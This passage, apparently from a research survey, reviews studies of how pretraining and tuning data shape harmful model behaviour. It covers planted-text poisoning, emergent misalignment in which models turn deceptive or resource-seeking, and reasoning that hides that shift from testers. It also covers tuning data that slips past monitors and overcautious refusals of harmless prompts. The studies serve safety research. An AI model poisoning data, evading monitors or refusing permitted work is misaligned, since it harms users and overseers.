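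OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, extends the experiment to a stronger model and more realistic tests. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and trained separate copies on 340 million tokens of the aligned or the misaligned documents. A third copy got neither. All three then went through supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it might hide differences between the copies.

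The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but with smaller gaps. The difference mostly disappeared in ordinary chat. The two models with extra documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The one with aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one with misaligned documents did better on difficult questions about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents on every chat test. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

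OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment more prominent, which could help the model learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. If so, part of what survives is familiarity with the topic, and a story about a treacherous AI could help as much as one about an honest AI. The experiment inserted only a fairly small amount of text, late in training, so text seen throughout pretraining could still have a stronger effect.

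Documents a model is trained on before alignment tuning can have a large effect when the tuning data can be interpreted in several ways. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, report that two models with identical alignment tuning can end up with different values depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how much conflicting evidence it takes to undo this effect.

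In one experiment, researchers invented a job in which the model acts as a dispatcher and chooses a crew for a trading voyage. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. After ordinary instruction tuning, they tuned each copy on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 92% of the time.

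Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured profit cut the charter-trained model's rate of following the charter from 90% to 13%. The opposite replacement cut the profit-trained model's rate of choosing profit from 92% to 46%. In conversation, however, the charter-trained model could still describe the charter, and it said about as often as before that it preferred following rules to making money.

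Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a smaller model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised tuning but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted charter phrases it had seen only in the documents, but still chose the more profitable crew.

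The claim that tuning does not erase what the base model learned therefore covers both knowledge and the tendency to act on it. In these experiments, knowledge from the documents survived, but the tendency to act on it often did not. A developer who asked the model about its values would have noticed no difference. The experiments added invented rules to an existing base model, so the numbers may not carry over to abuse or deception found throughout a natural corpus.

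Content present from the start of pretraining may survive later tuning better. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents. Another model wrote the comments to reflect a set of values, called a constitution. Some versions had the comments throughout training, and another had them only at the end. After identical tuning, only the models that had the comments from the start made better choices in moral dilemmas outside the training data.

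The researchers then removed from the tuning data every example that cited a particular article of the constitution, and repeated this for five articles. On average, a model with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without comments never cited it. The first model's citations of the missing article can only have come from pretraining, so some of what it learned there survived tuning.

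The tuning data still affected whether that content influenced behaviour. The model improved on moral dilemmas when the tuning answers were written in the same style as the comments, but most of the improvement disappeared with ordinary answers to the same prompts. Even an exact comparison of two corpora can therefore give different results with different tuning data.

Minder and colleagues also trained a model that never learned to predict harmful web pages, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. They kept these pages in the training batches but excluded them from the loss. After tuning, both this model and the ordinary one prioritised learning and creativity most when values conflicted. Excluding the harmful pages did not move the model towards the truthfulness and justice that the comments encouraged. This comparison measured only values, though, and the harmful pages may have had more influence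 on toxic language or compliance.

The two experiments gave different results on timing. Tice and colleagues found that late stories changed base models most, and that late aligned stories still worked well after tuning. Minder and colleagues found that late comments helped the model resist jailbreaks but barely changed its values. The documents, tuning data and tests all differed, so neither result gives a general rule about when harmful text does the most damage.

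### Planted text and model size

Researchers can measure a text's influence precisely by planting it in the corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied slanted comments of the kind anyone can post under a web page. From simulations on archived pages, they estimate that such comments could end up in about 0.13% of Common Crawl documents after filtering.

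Researchers trained models of five sizes on web text containing a small amount of planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then tuned each model on clean chat and safety data. The score is the share of new comparisons in which the model gives a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company. This table shows how far the score rose above that of a clean model of the same size when planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens.

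| Parameters | Rise in base model | Rise after instruction tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

All the base models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it in tuning. The exact shares for the two largest models are unreliable. The test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so a rise of one or two points is hard to distinguish from chance.

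The trend is also less reassuring at lower doses, which are more realistic because a comment is much shorter than the page around it. When planted text made up 0.001% of tokens, bias rose by 3.0 points in the base model with 65 million parameters and by 11.2 points in the one with 1.3 billion. After tuning, the rises were 1.8 and 2.3 points. Tuning removed a greater share of the added bias from the larger model, but about the same amount remained in both.

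At the largest model size, the amount of planted text made little difference after tuning. Planted text at 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens left rises of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. Format may matter more. When Graf and colleagues planted the same kind of claim without labels marking a question and an answer, the effect after tuning was 9.0 points in the smallest model but had disappeared in the largest. Most harmful web text isn't laid out as a conversation with an assistant, so results from chat-like planted text may overstate how much of the web text's effect would survive tuning.

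In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted text aimed at four unwanted behaviours in 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of the behaviours were still measurable after SFT and DPO, including a preference for one product or false claim over its alternative. The exception was compliance with harmful requests, but the models had not learned to comply coherently even before safety training, so this is not evidence that tuning erased the behaviour.

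For most of these behaviours, Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with model size, though larger models seemed more vulnerable to one of them. Their largest model was about five times the size of Graf and colleagues' largest. If the decline with size that Graf and colleagues found held generally, planted preferences should have almost vanished in the bigger models, but they did not.

Differences in training could explain the conflict. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens of pretraining text per parameter, so their largest model saw 20 times as much text as their smallest. Zhang and colleagues trained every size on 100 billion tokens, used different tuning data, and planted claims about many more subjects. Neither team varied size while holding all of these fixed.

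Minder and colleagues found a larger effect at larger scale. On their moral dilemmas, early comments gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens an advantage of about 2 points over ordinary pretraining. The advantage was 18 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the amount of data grew along with the model. The contrast with Graf and colleagues' result may arise because larger models keep more of what tuning reinforces and less of what it leaves out. The tuning data repeated the values in Minder and colleagues' comments, while nothing in Graf and colleagues' tuning data favoured Citroën.

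None of these curves can be reliably extended to a leading commercial model. Experiments on small models can show that content sometimes survives tuning, but developers can't yet use them to predict how much will survive in a model a hundred times larger.

### Harmful output that no training text contained

A chat model can inherit a behaviour without copying any text it was trained on. The definition compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without a body of text in the training data. For example, a model might write a cruel joke about a user's pet iguana that resembles nothing in the corpus. If removing abusive pages made cruel jokes rarer after the same tuning, the model inherited part of that tendency from those pages.

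Inheritance is harder to judge when the training data describes a behaviour but never demonstrates it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Models trained on documents that only said language models do this did it more, and models trained on documents that said the opposite did it less. The behaviour depended on the text, so it also counts as inherited.

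Minder and colleagues adopt one explanation: a base model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, each with consistent traits, because inferring who is speaking helps it predict the next word. Tuning then builds the assistant from a mixture of these speakers. If much of the corpus portrays AI systems as deceitful, an assistant introduced as an AI may take on some of that deceitfulness, even in situations the corpus doesn't describe. This would explain why Tice and colleagues' documents also changed choices on the held-out questions, but it remains a hypothesis.

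Documents that describe a behaviour seem to influence a model less than documents that demonstrate it. Baines and colleagues tuned models on examples that used only five of the charter's seven rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, charter documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank in both this model and a second one when the researchers replaced every demonstration of those two rules in the documents with descriptions. A corpus that only discusses a harmful behaviour would probably have less influence than one full of examples.

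Tracing novel output to a source is difficult because several kinds of text may produce the same behaviour. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a chat model deceives users in 30% of tests if its corpus contains science fiction about treacherous machines, crime novels about human swindlers, or both, and in 5% if it contains neither. If the corpus contains both, removing either one leaves the rate at 30%, so the formula gives an inheritance of zero for each. Removing both lowers the rate to 5%, which gives an inheritance of 25 percentage points. An experiment that removes only one kind of text can therefore miss behaviour that the model inherits from the corpus.

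Tice and colleagues' filtered base model still made misaligned choices 31% of the time. Some of these choices could come from stories about people who lie to keep power, or from guessing, which would produce a rate of 50% even if the model had inherited no harmful behaviour. Their experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The definition should also exclude text that only gave the model the ability to misbehave. A model that cheats on coding tests needs to know how to program, so removing all the code from its corpus would stop the cheating. But the tendency to cheat may have come from a reward in later training. A test for harmful inheritance should therefore remove only the abusive, deceptive or otherwise undesirable text. If the rate of cheating stays the same, the model did not inherit the cheating from that text, even if it could never have learned to cheat without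 the rest of the corpus.

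## What the fine-tuning data adds

Tuning data can make a chat model harmful even when the pretraining corpus stays the same. A model tuned on rude replies may copy their language. A model tuned only on helpful answers may learn to help with everything, including crimes. A model tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as wrong medical advice, may behave badly on subjects that the data never mentions. Screening tuning data for abusive words will catch the rude replies but not the data that causes the other two problems.

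### Copying the language of the data

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges an abusive comment and tries to calm the conversation. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had an instruction-tuned, 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 write such replies to 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums about American politics. To make some of the replies sound more like Reddit posts, they tuned several versions of the model on thousands of ordinary comments and replies from the same forums.

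A reply counted as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. In three configurations without further tuning, the model gave no toxic replies to the 128 comments, and its highest score was 0.43. A version tuned on MultiCONAN, a curated set of 500 pairs of hate speech and counterspeech, gave toxic replies 0.8% of the time. With the Reddit data added, the rate was 13.3%. One toxic reply from a Reddit-tuned version was about killing people before they could grow up to vote for Democrats.

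Across all the combinations tested, Reddit tuning multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 2% chance would become about 9%. Every version tuned on Reddit had also been tuned on MultiCONAN, so 4.7 is the effect of adding Reddit data to MultiCONAN, not of Reddit data alone.

Some versions also received ten earlier posts by the person who wrote the toxic comment, with an instruction to use them to personalise the reply, so the toxicity might have come from imitating that person rather than from the Reddit corpus. Cima and colleagues could check this because they had varied the tuning data and the user's history separately. Among Reddit-tuned versions, 9.9% of replies were toxic without the history and 7.6% with it. An untuned version given the history produced no toxic replies. They therefore attribute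 the toxicity to the corpus, in which 19.4% of comment–reply pairs exceeded the toxicity threshold, against 5.0% in MultiCONAN.

The average scores are less consistent. A third dataset, of human replies to hate speech on Reddit, was the cleanest of the three, with 1.5% of its text above the threshold, yet tuning on it raised the model's average toxicity from 0.05 to 0.14. Perspective may be giving high scores to replies that repeat an insult in order to object to it, which is a known error of the tool. Even so, the result is a reason not to predict a model's toxicity from the share of toxic text in its tuning data.

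Abusive replies were also less common than replies that failed to moderate. In one version tuned on both MultiCONAN and Reddit, 91% of replies contained no recognisable attempt at moderation, such as asking the user to be civil. The untuned model always made such an attempt when given the same comments and context. A toxicity filter on the output would remove the abusive replies, but most of the remaining replies would still make no attempt to moderate.

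The raters saw none of the toxic replies. To limit the workload, the researchers showed them only the 20 most typical replies from each version, and the toxic replies were all outliers.

### Learning to comply with everything

If instruction data contains no refusals, every example fits the rule "do what the user says", and a model tuned on it has no examples of treating a request for a poison differently from a request for a recipe. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that such a model becomes easier to misuse as it gets better at following instructions. They found that several popular open models, tuned only on general-purpose instructions, answered questions about how to commit crimes, often convincingly.

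Fine-tuning can make a model more harmful even if no one puts harmful text in the data. It can also make a model safer when the data wasn't assembled for safety. Models tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals. Bianchi and colleagues made models safer deliberately by adding a few hundred refusals to the fine-tuning data.

Data meant to teach safety can have problems of its own. Developers have trained more than 200 models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of preference judgments. For its "harmless" part, crowdworkers who were given no definition of harm tried to provoke a model into saying something harmful, then marked the more harmful of two answers. The other answer became the preferred one. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 of these preferred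 answers, a tenth of the total.

Only 11.8% of the answers were acceptable, in that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was a bad idea. In another 44.5%, the model merely failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers preferred them because the alternative was worse. If one answer gives a detailed method for stealing a car and the other a vague one, the vague answer goes into the dataset as the harmless choice. The auditors labelled each conversation only once, so the exact shares depend on their judgment.

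Training can teach a model to treat an answer as good when it was only less bad than the alternative. A common recipe, which Chehbouni and colleagues followed, starts with supervised tuning on the preferred answers and then applies DPO. The supervised step raises the probability of harmful preferred answers just as it does for good ones.

The researchers applied the recipe to three older base models, chosen because none had been through extensive safety training, and tested them on safe and unsafe prompts.

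| Base model | Unsafe prompts refused, helpful data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 61% | 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44% | 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 63% | 26% |

The flawed data did make the models refuse, though some of those refusals are doubtful. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it counted apologies for not understanding the question as refusals. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after tuning on the full data and 0.1% after tuning on the helpful data alone. Because so many of the preferred answers were failures, the models probably learned, in part, to respond as if confused.

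Base models have little habit of refusing, so the near-zero refusals in the first column probably mean that the helpful data didn't teach the models to refuse, not that it removed a habit they already had.

Training on the full data also made GPT-2 refuse safe prompts about some groups much more often than others. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset, where the conversations are full of slurs and crime, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful part. Removing the examples that named any of 50 identity groups reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every group.

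### From narrow bad examples to a broadly bad character

In the best-known case of bad behaviour spreading beyond the tuning data, recounted in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Betley and colleagues tuned models to write insecure code in response to prompts that had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Some said that AI should enslave humanity, according to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The Betley study was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment.

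In one control experiment, models tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so tuning on code was not the cause. In another, models tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose did not change either, so the flaws themselves didn't seem to be the cause. That left the implied intent. Someone who slips a vulnerability into code for an unsuspecting user is probably not a good person, and the model may have learned to behave like one who would.

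The educational control has not prevented misalignment in every study. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a model gave no misaligned answers before tuning. Across six measurements for each dataset, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from 1.8% to 5.3% after tuning on insecure code and from 4.5% to 8.0% after tuning on the educational version. The uncertainty on each figure is large, but the educational framing clearly didn't protect this model, which counts against the explanation based on intent.

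The effect is hard to measure because a damaged model can look like a malicious one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore counts misalignment as emergent only if tuning increases it on prompts outside the tuning subject, the bad content is also outside that subject, and the change isn't just lost ability. Early open-model versions did poorly on the last condition, with 6% misaligned answers and only 69% coherent ones, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. That paper's own three datasets, which include subtly bad medical advice, produced small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

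Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make it harmful in general because the general behaviour is, in some respects, easier to learn than the narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but only if training adds a KL divergence term, which penalises moving too far from the original model's output. Without this penalty, the model learns the general behaviour, which reaches a lower loss, survives small disturbances to the weights better, and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pretraining text.

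### How much bad data it takes

Most of these experiments compare all-bad data with all-good data, but a real dataset is more likely to be partly bad. Kaplan tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason step by step before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions. He changed only the proportion of subtly harmful answers between runs, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. The remaining answers were correct. He also tested a few of the same proportions on Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

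His main test, which was unrelated to medicine, used 180 differently worded probes to check whether the model would turn down chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. The first three rows below show how many percentage points lower each model's refusal rate on these probes was than that of the version tuned only on correct advice. The other rows show how often each model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

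| Harmful share of tuning data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | 0 | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Self-interest, Llama | 0 | – | – | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
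| Harmful medical answers, Llama | 0.4% | – | – | 26% | 40% | 53% |

With reasoning switched off, the damage grows fairly steadily with dose, and there is no obvious safe dose. The 4.7-point change at 25% is too small to distinguish statistically from zero, but it could equally be real. The medical figures are underestimates, since the classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. The true rate at the top dose may be nearer 70%.

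With reasoning on, the same models looked fine until 90% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have passed a model tuned on 75% bad advice, and a customer who later turned reasoning off to save money would have seen quite different behaviour. Very little reasoning was enough to hide the change. In a separate run with 75% harmful data, 256 tokens of reasoning cut the self-interest shift from 21 points to 5.

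Kaplan offers several explanations. The tuning examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first, or reasoning may allow the original safety training to take effect again. Misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so the model was apparently not hiding harmful aims behind polite answers. Most doses were tested with only one training run, and both models are small, so the dose at which harmful behaviour appears could well be different in other models.

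A small share of harmful data can also cause misalignment that standard questions don't reveal. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipe datasets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples were harmful. Neither model gave any misaligned answers to generic questions. Misaligned answers appeared when the questions contained cues related to the harmful examples, and they became more frequent as the share of harmful examples rose.

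### What screening misses

One defence is to read the tuning data, or have a model read it, and remove the bad examples. This works for a dataset full of insults but is less reliable for subtler material. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned.

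Diluting suspect data with clean data is also unreliable. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples did almost nothing alone but had a clear effect when mixed with clean ones. In one experiment, a model tuned only on the poisoned set gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly the same as before tuning. Tuning on a mixture that was 80% clean raised the rate to 16% under one kind of prompt but left it unchanged under an ordinary prompt. Clean data often does weaken a poison, as unrelated instruction data did in their tests. But an example's effect depends on what else is in the training set, so screening each example or dataset separately can't fully predict it.

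A training example's effect also depends on the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated how much individual examples contributed to emergent misalignment. The examples estimated to be harmful were broadly the same across models, but the most influential ones varied with model family and size, so a list of the worst examples for one model only partly applies to another.

### Taught or released

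When a model behaves badly after fine-tuning, it may have learned the behaviour from the fine-tuning data, or the fine-tuning may have brought back behaviour that the base model learned from the web and that earlier tuning had suppressed. A developer can address the first problem by fixing the data, but the second may recur with the next dataset, even if that dataset is clean.

One way to tell what harmful data adds is to tune a second copy of the model on harmless data of the same kind and size. Kaplan did this with correct advice. With reasoning off, Qwen refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests after tuning on correct medical advice than before, and Llama refused 19 points fewer. These figures rest on only 35 requests, and he had not planned the comparison in advance. Even so, correct medical advice contains no lessons in crime, so the tuning must have released an existing tendency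 to comply. Correct advice did not make either model detectably more self-interested, whereas harmful advice did. This is good evidence that compliance with harmful requests and emergent misalignment are separate problems, since the harmless data caused only the first.

Another clue is that Qi and colleagues used just ten harmful examples to bring back compliance, too few to have taught the model how to fulfil so many kinds of harmful request.

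Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. It requires fine-tuning on bad data, which suggests that the data teaches the behaviour, but bad medical advice contains no demonstrations of an AI grabbing resources. The model must have learned that elsewhere. Soligo et al. found that general misalignment also matters for predicting pretraining text, which suggests that it came from the pretraining corpus. Perhaps the bad advice hints at which of many familiar characters the model should play.

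Kaplan prefers the view that tuning erodes existing alignment and teaches nothing new. Erosion can't be the full explanation, because emergent misalignment also occurs in a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training and so had much less alignment to erode. Tuning on good advice also did not have the same effect as tuning on bad advice.

The cleanest test would vary the corpus and the tuning data together. Using the earlier notation, let $Y$ be the suspect tuning examples and $X$ the related text in the corpus. The part of the harm from $Y$ that depends on $X$ is

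$$[h(C, D + Y) - h(C, D)] - [h(C \text{ without } X,\; D + Y) - h(C \text{ without } X,\; D)]$$

In a hypothetical example, tuning on rude forum replies raises the rate of toxic answers from 2% to 12% in a model whose pretraining corpus contained abuse, but only from 1% to 3% in a model whose corpus contained none. Of the first model's 10-point increase, 8 points depended on the abuse in its corpus, and the tuning data could have produced only 2 without it.

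Tice and colleagues came close to running this test when they tuned their four models on bad advice. Even the filtered model became misaligned, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on stories about evil machines, though it may depend on stories about evil people, which the filter left in.

The Reddit replies lack a comparison with a model pretrained without abusive forum threads. Llama 2's pretraining corpus is private, so outside researchers would have to train a new model on an open corpus to make that comparison.

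## Whether safety tuning removes harmful behaviour or suppresses it

More tuning can usually reduce a chat model's toxic language, wherever it came from. In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) tried two methods on RedPajama-INCITE-Chat-3B and an instruction-tuned version of Falcon 7B.

Counter-narrative fine-tuning is ordinary instruction tuning on conversations in which someone answers hateful remarks with counterspeech. The reinforcement learning version uses a hate-speech classifier as the reward model and does not train the chat model on any examples of good replies.

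The researchers tested both on RealToxicityPrompts, using only prompts that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above.

| Toxicity of the model's output | Before | Counter-narrative tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama, toxic prompts | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| RedPajama, toxic prompts with toxic continuations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Falcon, toxic prompts | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Falcon, toxic prompts with toxic continuations | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

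The paper's table heading suggests that these figures are shares of toxic completions, but they could be average scores. Either way, RedPajama's toxicity on the harder prompts fell by 41% with counter-narratives and by 27% with reinforcement learning.

Scalena and colleagues also estimated how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the reply. They summarised this influence as an entropy, which is high when it is spread evenly and low when a few prompt words dominate. Counter-narrative tuning spread the influence more evenly, while reinforcement learning barely changed it. The two methods therefore changed the model in different ways, although their toxicity scores were similar. The researchers had not yet checked whether toxic words appear where a few prompt words dominate, so it is unclear whether this difference matters for safety.

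A low score also doesn't guarantee a sensible reply. In response to a racist remark about people's looks, the Falcon model tuned on counter-narratives called the remark offensive, while the one tuned by reinforcement learning complimented the writer's prose and said that we are all brothers and sisters.

Bianchi and colleagues measured how little safety data it takes to reduce compliance with harmful requests. They tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions, then read 50 of its answers to malicious instructions and found 44 unsafe. They then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the training data, mostly refusals written by GPT-3.5. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000, or about 3% of the data, reduced it greatly. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

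When trained with 2,000 safety examples, the model was overcautious in more than half of its answers to 50 harmless test prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". Models whose safety examples were questions ("How do I break into a house?") obeyed harmful instructions more often than models whose examples were instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Both results suggest that the models had partly learned to react to wording rather than harm.

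In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain and colleagues compared 62 models in 17 languages. Base models had an average toxicity of 0.281. Instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models scored clearly lower, and the two tuned groups barely differed from each other. The groups contained different models, so the comparison is rougher than testing the same model before and after tuning. Among models tuned on the same preference data, the choice of method, such as DPO or the usual RLHF algorithm, made no considerable difference to toxicity.

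Toxicity was generally higher in languages with less training text. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average toxicity rose from 0.197 in well-resourced languages to 0.216 in the least-resourced group. Of two versions of Gemma 7B tuned on English preference data, the one that learned from AI judgments was less toxic in English, and the one that learned from human judgments was less toxic in the other languages. A developer who tests only in English could easily choose the version that is more toxic in other languages.

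These results are for models from 2024 or earlier, measured immediately after tuning. Later studies that examined the internals of tuned networks and retrained them found that tuning often changes little inside the network, and that retraining can quickly bring back the old behaviour.

### The case for suppression

Many researchers say that alignment is not unlearning. They argue that tuning must have suppressed the harmful behaviour rather than removed it, because the tuned network still represents the harmful ability and small changes bring the behaviour back. Both premises have good experimental support, but they are not enough to prove the conclusion, because a behaviour that is very easy to learn would also come back quickly after true removal.

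### What tuning leaves in the network

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced toxic language through GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Each of its 24 layers has a block that stores 4,096 pairs of vectors. The key $k_i$ responds to some pattern in the network's current state $x$, and the value $v_i$ is what the block adds to that state in response:

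$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. A value vector therefore has an effect only when the state matches its key. Some value vectors make particular words more probable.

Lee and colleagues looked for toxic value vectors by first training a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the network's internal state. They then selected the 128 value vectors that aligned most closely with the classifier's toxic direction. Several of these promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the final layer's state cut toxicity on a set of difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors do help produce toxic text.

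The researchers then applied DPO with pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the model's weights, including the toxic vectors, hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means the same direction. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the state $x$ away from the toxic keys.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before DPO the product $x \cdot k_i$ is 2 for some toxic key, which gives its value vector a weight of about 1.95. DPO shifts the state so that the product falls to 0.2 and the weight to 0.12. The toxic vector is still there but contributes almost nothing. If someone makes the key ten times longer, the product is 2 again and the weight returns to about 1.95. Lee and colleagues did this to seven keys, and toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above the level before DPO.

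This account fits newer models less well. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three more recent models. In each untuned model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons (key-value pairs) to their post-DPO activity. If DPO works by reducing the activity of these neurons, this change alone should remove most of the toxicity.

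| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% |

The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half moved against toxicity and the others towards it, and the difference produced the improvement. When Yang and colleagues copied the activity of all the neurons that had moved against toxicity, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model. The value vectors before and after tuning again had a similarity of 0.99, so tuning barely changes the stored vectors in these models either, but it does not work by avoiding a small set of toxic ones.

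Toxicity is hard to remove deliberately. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, a 2026 paper, reports that a method similar to one used to erase factual knowledge worked poorly on toxicity. It attributes this to toxicity being spread across the model's layers.

Even a model that had lost all tendency to be abusive should still have some representation of abuse, because it needs one to recognise abuse, object to it or moderate a forum. Finding that representation after safety tuning is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the tendency was suppressed rather than removed.

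Information can also survive without making a behaviour any easier to restore. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a model that has a single parameter $\theta$, which starts at zero. The model trains once on a harmful example whose label $Y$ is either +1 or −1, then on $n$ harmless examples with the label 0. With learning rate $\eta$, the parameter ends at

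$$\theta = \eta\,(1-\eta)^n\, Y$$

If the learning rate is 0.1 and there are 50 harmless examples, $\theta$ is about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The harmful label can still be read exactly from the sign of $\theta$. But the model's loss on the harmful example is 0.4995, compared with 0.5 for a model that never saw it, so relearning the label takes almost as long as learning it for the first time. By the definition used here, the behaviour has been removed even though the information is still present. A test for suppression therefore has to measure how easily the behaviour comes back.

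### How little brings the behaviour back

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied small networks whose abilities they knew in advance. In one experiment, a network learned in pretraining to count the letter "a" in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings that always had one more "b" than "a", so the network could get the right answer by still counting "a" and adding one.

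A wrapper is a small addition that fine-tuning makes on top of an existing ability. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count "a". Fine-tuning could change the underlying computation more deeply if the learning rate was higher and the data offered no shortcut, so wrappers are common but not inevitable.

Refusals in chat models seem to be a similarly economical solution. The probability that a model writes a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of the first token times the probability of everything after it:

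$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

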